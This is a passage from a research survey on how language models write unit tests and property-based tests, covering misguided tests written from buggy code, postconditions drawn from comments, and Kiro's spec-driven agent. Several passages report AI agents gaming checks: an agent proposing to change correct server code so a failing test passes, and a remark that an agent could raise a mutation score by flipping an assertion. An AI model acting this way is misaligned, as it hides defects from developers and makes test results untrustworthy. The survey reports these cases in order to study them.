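The faulty function passes the property on every list, and a correct one fails it on [0, 1]. A model that misunderstood what a median is could write the same property without seeing the code. So a misunderstanding of the task should carry over to properties almost unchanged, and generating more inputs won't reveal it.

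Generated inputs should help expose faults that the unit tests missed only because none of them used the right value. The experiment doesn't show how many of the 75 survivors were missed for this reason. The gain may be modest, since Tanaka and colleagues' property tests, written from problem descriptions, caught no more bugs than their example tests did.

### Models writing properties for their own programs

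Nobody seems to have repeated the Luxembourg comparison with properties, but two studies come close.

Haeri and Ghelichi had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write properties from short requests, without seeing the code, and ran them on 30 faulty programs, half written by Sonnet and half by Claude Haiku 4.5. The properties caught 28 of the 30 faults, while example tests whose prompt asked for edge cases caught 18. Since the properties missed only two faults, they caught at least 13 of Sonnet's own 15, so a model can catch its own mistakes this way.

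However, random inputs are unusually good at exposing these faults, because the faults were missing checks for invalid input. One function restricts a number to a range but doesn't check whether the lower limit is above the upper one. A generator that draws the two limits separately will soon produce such a case. Another task was to merge intervals, including ones that touch, and all six programs for it were correct. Two of the 15 sets of properties rejected a correct program because they required an error for the Roman numeral IIII, which the reference solution reads as four.

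The other study is closer to the work of a coding agent. Shukla and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write Hypothesis tests for 25 web applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. Opus 5 had built ten of them and Claude Opus 4.6 the rest. In one comparison, the agent took its properties from either the requirements alone or the code alone, and in both cases it could then use the code to turn them into working tests. A check of its tool calls confirmed that it never opened the code early when told to start from the requirements.

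Properties from the code exposed 117 candidate bugs and properties from the requirements exposed 78, with 37 in common. The Luxembourg result would suggest the opposite, but the two studies count different things. Konstantinou and his colleagues tested whether tests detect a particular wrong answer. Shukla and colleagues counted bugs of any kind, and many bugs are visible without knowing what the user wanted. In their main comparison, which used somewhat different prompts, 21 of the 43 bugs that only the code-based method found involved badly handled input, such as a malformed quantity that crashes a shopping cart, compared with 9 of the 56 that only the method that began with the requirements found.

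The paper's counts for each application show that Opus 5 found 53 candidate bugs with the code-based method in the ten applications it had built, and 57 when it began with the requirements. The properties a model writes for its own code therefore find many bugs, even when it derives them from that code. But nobody knows how many bugs those applications contain, so these counts don't give a detection rate to compare with the 25% and 14%. Another instance of Opus 5 also judged which failures were bugs, although two of the researchers checked 25 of the candidates and agreed that all 25 were real defects.

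A bug in an Opus 5 application shows what a property taken from the code can miss. The application is a chat service whose requirements let a member with the right permission remove anyone who doesn't outrank them, including someone of equal rank. The server applied this rule correctly, but the separate check that decides whether to show the "remove" button wrongly excluded members of equal rank. The code-based property required only that the two checks agree. It correctly failed on two members of equal rank, but the agent then proposed changing the server to match the button, which would have made the test pass and left both checks wrong.

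## An experiment on tests written from buggy code

The faulty programs in the Luxembourg experiment came from language models, whereas *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, by Junda Zhao, Shurui Zhou and Eldan Cohen of the University of Toronto, uses bugs that people left in real Java projects. It compares the tests a model writes when given a buggy method (a function that belongs to a class) with the tests it writes when given the corrected version. These are again unit tests rather than properties, and since people wrote the bugs, the results don't show how models handle their own mistakes.

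### 318 methods in two versions

The bugs come from Defects4J, a collection of 854 bugs from 17 open-source projects. It includes the code before and after the developers fixed each bug. The researchers kept 318 methods that exist in both versions and that a test can call directly. These methods are affected by 233 of the bugs.

Eleven models wrote tests for these methods. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, did so with and without step-by-step reasoning, so there are 13 sets of results. Newer models have replaced most of the eleven. Each prompt contained a method, some surrounding code (such as the other methods in its class) and a request for unit tests. For each method, every model got one prompt with the buggy version and one with the fixed version.

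The researchers then ran each test on both versions, which gives four possible results:

| | Passes on the fixed code | Fails on the fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the buggy code** | Doesn't detect the bug | Misguided |
| **Fails on the buggy code** | Effective | Wrong about both versions |

A misguided test does more harm than a test that merely misses the bug. It passes while the bug is present and fails once somebody fixes it, so a developer or a coding agent may conclude that the fix is wrong.

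### Two texts that should be equal

One of the methods is StringUtils.equals, from the Apache Commons Lang library, which checks whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java can store text in several types of object, including String and StringBuilder, and the method should ignore the difference. This is the buggy version:

```java
public static boolean equals(CharSequence cs1, CharSequence cs2) {
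    if (cs1 == cs2) return true;
    if (cs1 == null || cs2 == null) return false;
    return cs1.equals(cs2);
}
```

The last line uses the String type's own equals method, which returns true only if the other object is also a String. A String and a StringBuilder that both contain "abc" therefore count as different. A model that saw this code wrote the following test:

```java
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
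```

The model picked an input that triggers the bug and wrote the wrong expected result. The fixed version compares the characters whenever the two objects aren't both Strings. When the same model saw that version, it wrote the same test but with assertTrue.

### Counting misguided tests

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* had used a simpler measure, which counted every test that passed on the incorrect code as misguided by that code. By this measure, 34.8% of tests were misguided when the prompt contained incorrect code, but so were 26.3% of tests from prompts with correct code, even though those prompts did not include the incorrect code.

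The measure overstates the effect because faulty code gives the right answer on most inputs. A correct test, such as one that checks that StringUtils.equals returns false for "abc" and "abd", can pass on both the buggy and the fixed code. In the Toronto experiment, 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the fixed code. The other 6% were misguided, so the older measure would have given a figure about 16 times too high. The 8.5-point gap between the two kinds of prompt in the earlier study is better evidence that incorrect code misleads models.

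With the stricter definition, the effect of buggy code is still clear. These are averages over the 13 sets of results:

| | Buggy code in the prompt | Fixed code in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Misguided tests | 3.84% | 0.46% |
| Effective tests | 2.98% | 8.51% |

The percentages are low because most tests don't exercise the bug. Each method got about 11 tests. When the prompt included the buggy code, an average of 62 of the 318 methods had at least one misguided test. Only 45 methods (14%) had at least one effective test.

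The fall from 8.51% to 2.98% partly reflects how much the fixed code helps the model, since it often contains a line for exactly the case that the buggy version gets wrong. A fairer comparison is with a third kind of prompt, which included the method's surroundings but left out its code. The buggy code was worse for finding the bug than no code. Without the code, a slightly smaller share of the tests was effective (2.52%), but these tests were spread over more methods (55 instead of 45), and the number of methods with a misguided test fell from 62 to 29.

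### Reasoning models copy bugs more often

Models that reason before they answer did better than the others when given fixed code, but worse when given buggy code. With fixed code, 8.99% of their tests were effective, compared with 7.96% for the other models. With buggy code, 2.54% of their tests were effective and 4.61% were misguided, compared with 3.51% and 2.94% for the other models. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the reasoning models, wrote 130 misguided tests and 36 effective ones from buggy code.

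The two groups mostly contain different models, but the two models that ran in both modes also did worse with buggy code when they reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of misguided tests rose from 3.22% to 3.92%, and its share of effective tests fell from 3.96% to 2.50%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed in the same direction, though by less. Reasoning may help a model work out precisely what the code does, including what it does wrong. But with fixed code, both models' shares of effective tests also fell slightly when they reasoned, from 7.72% to 7.41% for Gemini and from 8.49% to 8.17% for Claude. The other reasoning models' advantage with fixed code may therefore have causes besides reasoning.

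Across the 13 sets of results, the share of effective tests written from fixed code correlated at 0.72 with the share of misguided tests written from buggy code. The researchers conclude that the models best able to write correct tests may also be the easiest to mislead. The earlier study found no strong link between a model's coding ability and how easily incorrect code misled it, but it used older models and a different measure.

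### How probable a model finds each test

The researchers also looked for the effect in the probabilities that models assign to text. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The sequence score of a test T, given code C in the prompt, is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) · Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

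Here |T| is the number of tokens in the test and tᵢ is the i-th token. The score is negative, and a score closer to zero means that the model assigns the test a higher probability. The companies behind closed models don't provide the necessary probabilities, so three open models scored the tests. Each scored only tests written by other companies' models, so that it couldn't give higher scores to its own style.

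| Scoring model | Misguided tests, given buggy code | Misguided tests, given fixed code | Effective tests, given buggy code | Effective tests, given fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.21 | −1.31 | −1.30 | −1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −1.59 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.29 | −2.43 | −2.50 | −2.42 |

All three models assigned higher probability to misguided tests than to effective ones when given the buggy code. When given the fixed code, two of them assigned clearly higher probability to the effective tests, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no difference. Small differences per token add up over a whole test. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 0.10 makes each token about 10% more probable on average, and a 50-token test about 150 times more probable.

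This is weaker evidence than the test results because most misguided tests came from prompts with buggy code, and any test is likely to seem more probable when shown with the code it was written from.

### Replacing the code with a description

As a remedy, the researchers first have the model read the method and write a docstring describing what the method is meant to do. They instruct it not to quote the code, which might be buggy. They then ask for tests in a new prompt that contains this description instead of the code. This adds only one call to the model.

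In a more elaborate version, the model first looks for logical mistakes and missing safeguards, such as a check for empty input. It then describes how the method would behave if these problems were fixed. The table compares both versions of the remedy with the alternatives, again as averages over the 13 sets of results.

| What the model sees when it writes the tests | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Methods with a misguided test | Methods with an effective test |
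|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 62 | 45 |
| Buggy code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 61 | 52 |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 3.85% | 3.06% | 66 | 54 |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% | 29 | 55 |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 48 | 73 |
| Description only, after looking for bugs | 1.91% | 4.98% | 42 | 87 |

The full remedy raised the number of methods whose bug the tests exposed from 45 to 87, which is still only 27% of the 318 methods.

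While the code stayed in the prompt, adding the description helped little, much as in the Luxembourg experiment, and telling the model to look for bugs and write tests as if they had been fixed was no better. The exception was Grok-4, whose number of methods with an effective test rose from 60 to 91 with this instruction, though the full remedy raised it to 113.

The models wrote the fewest misguided tests when they were given neither the code nor the description, but mostly because they were guessing. Only 57% of those tests passed on at least one of the two versions, compared with 81% of the tests written from a description.

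One of the researchers' examples shows why it helps to look for bugs before writing the description. A method inserts text into the HTML code for a tooltip, and the buggy version doesn't escape special characters such as quotation marks. With the simpler prompt, the model wrote in its description that the text "should be properly escaped" before it reaches the method, which turned the bug into a requirement for the caller. It then wrote three misguided tests and no effective ones. When it looked for bugs first, the model wrote that the method itself should escape the text, and it produced five effective tests and no misguided ones.

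The first description would be just as harmful in a property-based test. It would justify a generator that leaves out special characters, and the property would then pass because it never ran on the inputs that trigger the bug, as in the PBT-Bench tests that used assume() to discard such inputs.

### False alarms and repeated repairs

The description in the tooltip example also said that the method returns an empty title if there is no text, but neither version of the method has this rule. Invented rules like this cause tests to fail on both versions. About 16% of tests did so when the model worked from the buggy code or the simple description, and 18% when it looked for bugs first. Even with the full remedy, for every test that failed because of the bug, about three or four failed because the test was wrong.

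Developers usually don't know whether their code has a bug, so the researchers also tried the remedy on the fixed versions. Of the tests written from a description, 39.0% failed on this correct code, compared with 37.5% of those written from the code itself. Both figures seem to include tests that didn't compile, about a fifth of the total. The remedy therefore adds few false alarms, though both methods produce many.

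Coding agents usually repair tests that don't run. To imitate this, the researchers returned the error messages to the model for up to three rounds. With the buggy code in the prompt, the repairs added an average of 32 misguided tests and 18 effective ones. With the description instead, they added 18 misguided tests and 36 effective ones.

### How often the bug gets into the description

The model writes its description from the buggy code, so the bug can get into the description too. One researcher and an outside programmer read all 636 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus wrote after looking for bugs. The remedy had reduced misguided tests the most and the least for these two models. The two readers agreed well, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.84.

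| Description | Model | Number | With a misguided test | With an effective test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct behaviour | Gemini | 198 | 13 | 80 |
| States the correct behaviour | Qwen | 151 | 11 | 55 |
| States neither the bug nor the correct behaviour | Gemini | 72 | 6 | 14 |
| States neither the bug nor the correct behaviour | Qwen | 101 | 6 | 17 |
| Contains the bug | Gemini | 48 | 24 | 6 |
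| Contains the bug | Qwen | 66 | 23 | 14 |

The bug carried over into 15% of Gemini's descriptions and 21% of Qwen's. When it did, Gemini wrote a misguided test in half of the cases and Qwen in about a third.

Even when the description stated the correct behaviour, the tests missed the bug in about 60% of the methods. The most likely reason is that no test used an input that triggered the bug. Of the bugs that runnable tests missed in *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024), 75% were missed for this reason, though the models in that study were older.

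Property-based tests should do better here. The description of StringUtils.equals leads directly to the property that comparing any string s with a StringBuilder containing s must return true. This property fails on the buggy version for every s. But the model still has to write a test that mixes the two types. If its generator produces only Strings, the test can run on a million pairs without finding the bug.

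The remedy depends on the model correctly guessing what the method should do. For StringUtils.equals, the name and general knowledge are enough. A model couldn't use them to guess a rule specific to one business, such as a shop's discount threshold, and if the code contained the wrong threshold, the model would probably copy it into the description. The researchers acknowledge that the remedy may work less well for specialised or private software.

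The models may also have seen the fixed code in training, since Defects4J consists of well-known public projects. The researchers argue that the models weren't simply recalling memorised tests, because results improved when a description replaced the code. But a model could recall the fixed code when it writes the description, so some of the gain may not carry over to new code.

### Coverage and mutation scores on buggy code

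Developers don't have a corrected version of the code to compare with, so they often judge tests by coverage or by mutation score, the share of mutants that the tests kill. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, examined whether tests with higher scores find more real bugs. They used the same methods and models, which had written about 101,000 tests.

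For tests written from the fixed code, average branch coverage and average mutation score were both useful for comparing models. Each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs found, though with only 13 data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95. The scores were much less useful for comparing sets of tests by the same model, where the correlations were weak.

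For tests written from the buggy code, coverage had only a weak correlation with bug detection, even between models. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) lists four conditions for a test to reveal a fault. The test has to run the faulty line, the line has to put the program in a wrong state, that state has to affect the output, and the test has to detect the wrong output. Coverage measures only the first. The misguided test for StringUtils.equals meets the first three conditions, but its assertion accepts the wrong output. The correct test runs the same lines of the buggy method, so both tests have the same coverage.

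Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores for tests written from buggy code, because they consider the method inapplicable there. A test can kill a mutant only if it passes on the original program, which rules out tests that expose a bug in that program.

The score can then reward the wrong test. For example, if a mutant of the buggy StringUtils.equals always returns true on its last line, it happens to give the right answer for "abc" and a StringBuilder that contains "abc".

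| Test | Buggy code | Mutant | Effect on the mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects false (misguided) | Passes | Fails | Kills the mutant |
| Expects true (effective) | Fails | Passes | None, because the test must be left out |

The misguided test gets credit for rejecting the right answer, as slow_merge did in the worked example. It would also reject the developers' fix. The effective test gets no credit, and somebody has to remove it or change its assertion before the mutation tool can run. If a coding agent has to raise the mutation score of code it has just written, the quickest way to deal with that failing test is to change assertTrue to assertFalse.

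## Properties written from a person's stated intent

In the Toronto experiment, a model had to guess from a buggy method what the method was meant to do. If somebody has written down what they want, a model doesn't have to guess. It can turn that text into a property, and the person can check whether the property matches what they meant.

### Postconditions from comments

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, tested whether models can write postconditions from a description of what a function should do. A postcondition is an assertion that relates a function's output to its input and must hold whenever the function finishes normally. It can serve as the oracle in a property-based test, which also needs a generator to produce inputs.

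One of their examples is a HumanEval function that removes every number that occurs more than once in a list, so [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. The written description leaves open whether one copy of each repeated number should stay. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading. In essence they are these, where xs is the input and result is the output:

```python
assert len(set(result)) == len(set(xs))
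assert all(xs.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

The first line requires the output to have as many distinct values as the input, so one copy of the 2 must stay. The second line requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input, which is what the programmer meant. A programmer who sees both lines can pick the right one, even if they hadn't noticed that their description was ambiguous. But the second line is still far from a full specification. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because its output contains no number that could break the rule.

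Endres and colleagues evaluated postconditions in two ways. They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test input, with an average of 775 inputs per problem. Because `assert True` always passes this test, they also calculated the share of faulty programs that each correct postcondition rejects. GPT-3.5 wrote the faulty programs, some in failed attempts to solve the problem and others because the researchers asked for an error. Half of the problems had at least 55 distinct faulty programs.

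They also tried two prompts, one for a postcondition that covers the whole function and one for a simpler postcondition that covers a single aspect. These are GPT-4's results when it saw only the description:

| Prompt asks for | Correct postconditions | Problems with a correct one in ten attempts | Faulty programs rejected, on average | Postconditions that reject every faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
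| The whole function | 63% | 144 of 164 | 85% | 35% |
| One aspect | 77% | 158 of 164 | 52% | 9% |

Simpler postconditions were more often correct and caught much less. The paper's headline figures, correct postconditions for up to 96% of problems and up to 81% of buggy programs rejected, come from different prompts, so a user can't expect both at once. (The 81% counts only the faulty programs that GPT-3.5 wrote by accident, which were harder to catch.)

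The researchers then sorted 900 of the simpler postconditions by category. Nearly half checked the output's type, for example that it is an integer, and such checks rejected only 27% of the faulty programs. Equations relating the output to the input rejected 89%, but only 17.5% of the postconditions contained one.

### Real bugs

Endres and colleagues ran a harder trial on 525 bugs from Defects4J, using the comments in the source file as the description. Postconditions from GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, exposed 64 of the bugs, or 12%.

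One of these bugs was in a method that wraps text to a given width. Its comment describes the width as the number of characters per line, but the method made some lines too long. GPT-4 wrote this without seeing the method's code:

```java
assert rVal.toString().lines().allMatch(line -> line.length() <= width);
```

GPT-4 found 47 bugs when the prompt included the buggy method's code and 35 when it didn't. This is the opposite of the Luxembourg result, where seeing faulty code made tests worse. Endres and colleagues suspect the code helped because the comments often said too little. The postconditions also compiled more often when the model saw the code. Another possible reason is that a postcondition has no expected value for the model to copy.

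The count of 64 bugs measures only the assertions, because each postcondition ran on the developers' own tests, at least one of which was known to trigger the bug. In a property-based test, the generator would have to find such an input.

The researchers also tried Daikon, an older tool that infers postconditions from a program's behaviour during test runs. On 101 bugs, only three of its postconditions distinguished the buggy code from the fixed code, and two of those three were wrong for other inputs. The comparison is slightly biased against Daikon, because the language models or another tool had already found all 101 bugs. But Daikon was unlikely to find many bugs anyway, because it keeps only postconditions that hold for the current code.

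### Correct but incomplete

Newer models still often write postconditions that are correct but incomplete. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) covers 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. A set of postconditions was counted as complete only if it was correct and also rejected every mutant of the method (about 24 on average). GPT-5's sets were correct 48% of the time and complete 26% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's sets were correct more often (63%) but complete less often (21%). These figures are averages over prompts that included the method's description, its code, or both.

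In a sample of 50 misses by correct sets, 78% occurred because the postconditions specified too little about the return value, often only its type or a rough range. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, another 2026 study, calls such postconditions partial. Its example requires only that a sorted list be as long as the original, so a function that sorts in the wrong direction would pass.

In a sample of 50 incorrect sets, 54% misused the specification language, and another 34% required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported. A short guide to the language helped. With the guide, the description and the code, Claude reached 81% correctness but only 28% completeness.

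The gap between correct and complete was widest when the models saw only the description. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the methods average 30 lines and their comments about 45 words, so even a perfect author couldn't recover every detail from the comment. A person who wants those details checked has to state them somewhere.

### From requirement to counterexample in Kiro

Amazon's Kiro, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, tries to get people to state more of what they want before the agent writes any code. It added property-based testing on 17 November 2025, according to *Getting Started with Property-Based Testing in Kiro* (2025), an outside developer's account of trying it.

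The user describes a feature, and the agent expands the description into requirements in EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), where a typical requirement has the form "WHEN … THE System SHALL …". The agent then writes a design document, which includes properties linked to the requirements they came from. A task list, the code and the tests follow.

Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* gives the example of a traffic light simulator that must never show a green light in two directions at the same time. The agent restates this requirement as the property that, for any sequence of operations, at most one direction is green at every moment. It then writes a Hypothesis test and a generator that produces sequences such as a change of signal followed by the end of an emergency. Hypothesis runs 100 sequences and shrinks any that fail. The agent can use the counterexample to repair the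 code, or ask the developer whether to change the code, the requirement or the test.

| Item | Who produces it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The person | Writes it |
| Requirements | The agent | Reviews and comments on them |
| Properties | The agent | Reviews them as part of the design |
| Code | The agent | Can review it |
| Test and generator | The agent | Decides whether to run them, since they are optional by default |
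| Counterexample | Hypothesis | Chooses what to change, if the agent asks |

The person writes only the first item and can approve the others with very little effort. Kiro's *Using specs for complex work* tells users they can accept a design by typing "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). According to the same guide, tests often come last in the task list. In that case, the property is stated in words before the code is written, but the agent may be able to see the code when it writes the test.

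Some of Kiro's other modes weaken the link to the person's words. Kiro describes Quick Spec as producing the requirements, design and tasks in one pass "without approval gates". Kiro's *New spec types* explains that in the design-first mode, the agent derives the requirements from a design it has already generated. A mistake in the design can therefore become a requirement. The mode for fixing bugs deliberately uses the existing code as an oracle. According to Kiro's *The bug fix paradox*, the agent proposes which inputs trigger the bug and what should happen for them, and the user reviews both before the agent writes code or tests. For all other inputs, the tests require the repaired program to behave as it did before, which also preserves any unnoticed bugs.

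Amazon claims that property-based testing finds bugs more effectively than example tests and gives much stronger evidence of correctness. It supports this with worked cases rather than measurements. In the comparisons described earlier, Haeri and Ghelichi's properties did better than example tests, while Tanaka and colleagues found no significant difference. Amazon's launch text, reprinted in SMEStreet's *Kiro Rolls Out New IDE Features For Smarter Spec-Based Coding*, also presents property tests as an answer to models that change tests instead of fixing code. But Kiro's agent writes the property tests and can suggest changing one that fails, so the protection depends on whether the developer accepts the change. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* does warn that a property that is too weak or wrong will pass while the program misbehaves.

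### Asking the person what they meant

A property can also faithfully express a requirement that is unclear. Kiro has an optional check for this, and its *Requirements analysis* gives a good reason for involving the user: "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user."

One example is a requirement to "remove the record" when an owner deletes a property listing, which could mean erasing the record or only hiding it. To detect the ambiguity, a language model translates the requirement into formal logic several times, and a reasoning program groups the translations that mean the same thing. If a few meanings dominate, Kiro shows the user a situation in which they differ and asks which meaning is right.

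This works only if the model's translations differ. If the model interprets "overlapping" in the strict sense every time, as the agent in the worked example might, the translations all match and Kiro accepts that interpretation without asking the user. Users can also let a language model choose the answers for them, which leaves no person involved in a step that was meant to require one.

The check can also add rules. In the same example, it added a requirement to refuse the deletion if the property has active leases. That may be sensible, but nobody had made that business decision, and the user has to notice the addition among eight requirements.

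### What approval is worth

TiCoder has users judge tests before it shows them code. A model writes several programs and several tests, and TiCoder picks a test that some of the programs pass and others fail. After the user judges the test, TiCoder discards the programs that are inconsistent with the user's answer.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 15 programmers from industry and academia. Each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had one correct program and four faulty ones from GPT-3.5, and the participant had to say which, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five programs. With the other two, participants first answered questions about two model-written tests.

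| Assistant | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether each test should pass | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for the correct output of each test | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The gain from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the gain to 64% and the differences in time are not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load. Participants who judged the tests correctly had only three or four programs left to choose from, which made a lucky guess slightly more likely, but not nearly enough to explain the doubling.

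Participants did notice some wrong tests. One task was to recognise two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and a model-written test expected "Hello_world" to match. Everyone who judged that test rejected it.

A less reassuring result came from a task to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it. But when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half of them said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if the model had suggested 3. Someone who approves a plausible test may therefore simply have seen nothing wrong with it. With about five people for each combination of task and assistant, the study was too small to show how common this is.

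A wrong approval can do real harm, because TiCoder then discards every correct program. The larger trials in the same paper avoid this problem by using a simulated user who always answers correctly. After five answers, GPT-4-turbo's top-ranked program was right on 86% of MBPP problems, up from 70%. The researchers treat such figures as an upper limit for real users. (The abstract reports an average gain of 46 points across models, but the gains in the results table average about 34.)

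TiCoder's users judged single examples, which is easier than judging a property. To see that the second postcondition for the duplicates function is too weak, a programmer has to realise unprompted that it allows an empty result. A tool could instead ask whether the function may return an empty list for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which almost anyone could answer. PROBE, which searches for wrong programs that satisfy a property, could supply such cases, and Kiro's requirements analysis already asks about some behaviour that the requirements allow. Asking people about specific cases seems a better use of their attention than asking them to approve the property.

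### A favourites list that forgets

Kiro's documentation illustrates properties with an app for selling cars: whenever a user adds a car to their favourites, the system must show it in their list. A test for this could look as follows:

```python
@given(users, cars)
def test_favourite_appears(user, car):
    app = App()
    app.add_favourite(user, car)
    assert car in app.favourites(user)
```

The test follows the requirement almost word for word, so a reviewer would probably approve it. Now suppose the app contains this function:

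```python
def add_favourite(self, user, car):
    self.lists[user] = [car]
```

Suppose the requirement is that users can save a car to their favourites, but the code replaces the whole list with the new car. A property test that starts with an empty list and adds one car passes for every user and every car, but a customer who saves a second car loses the first. The requirement doesn't cover earlier favourites because people assume that adding a car keeps the others.

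A better test adds several cars and then checks the whole list:

```python
@given(users, st.sets(cars))
def test_all_favourites_appear(user, chosen):
    app = App()
    for car in chosen:
        app.add_favourite(user, car)
    assert set(app.favourites(user)) == chosen
```

This property fails as soon as Hypothesis generates two cars. It would still miss an implementation that keeps a single list for all customers, because that fault appears only with a second customer.

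### One agent, one requirement, code and property

When the same agent writes both the code and the property from a requirement, the test inputs can still be partly independent of the agent. In *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, Dakwala describes a case from Amazon's own use of Kiro. The agent wrote code that stores a user's access key for each online service under that service's name. It also wrote a round-trip property, which requires that saving a key under any name and then loading it returns the same key.

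On the 75th trial, the test failed for a service named `__proto__`. In JavaScript, this name refers to the parent an object inherits from, so saving text under it had no effect, and loading it returned an empty object. The string came from fast-check, the JavaScript counterpart of Hypothesis. The library's developers had included it because it often causes bugs, so neither the agent nor the user had to think of it. Dakwala acknowledges that attackers couldn't have exploited the fault as the code stood, though later changes might have made it dangerous.

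Running the program is also an independent check, because the JavaScript engine determines what the code does regardless of what the agent believes, so the agent in the worked example could still catch its own slips and crashes.

The code and the test no longer come from independent readings of the requirement. If the agent thinks the duplicates function should keep one copy of each number, it will write both code that does so and the first of GPT-4's two postconditions, and the test will pass as it did in the worked example. The user may have approved the requirement, but "remove duplicates" fits both readings.

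If the agent also wrote the requirement, as in Kiro, it can carry a misreading of the original request into the requirement, the property and the code, and the user's review is the only independent check. The user can make that check much stronger by adding an example of their own, such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] → [1, 3, 4].
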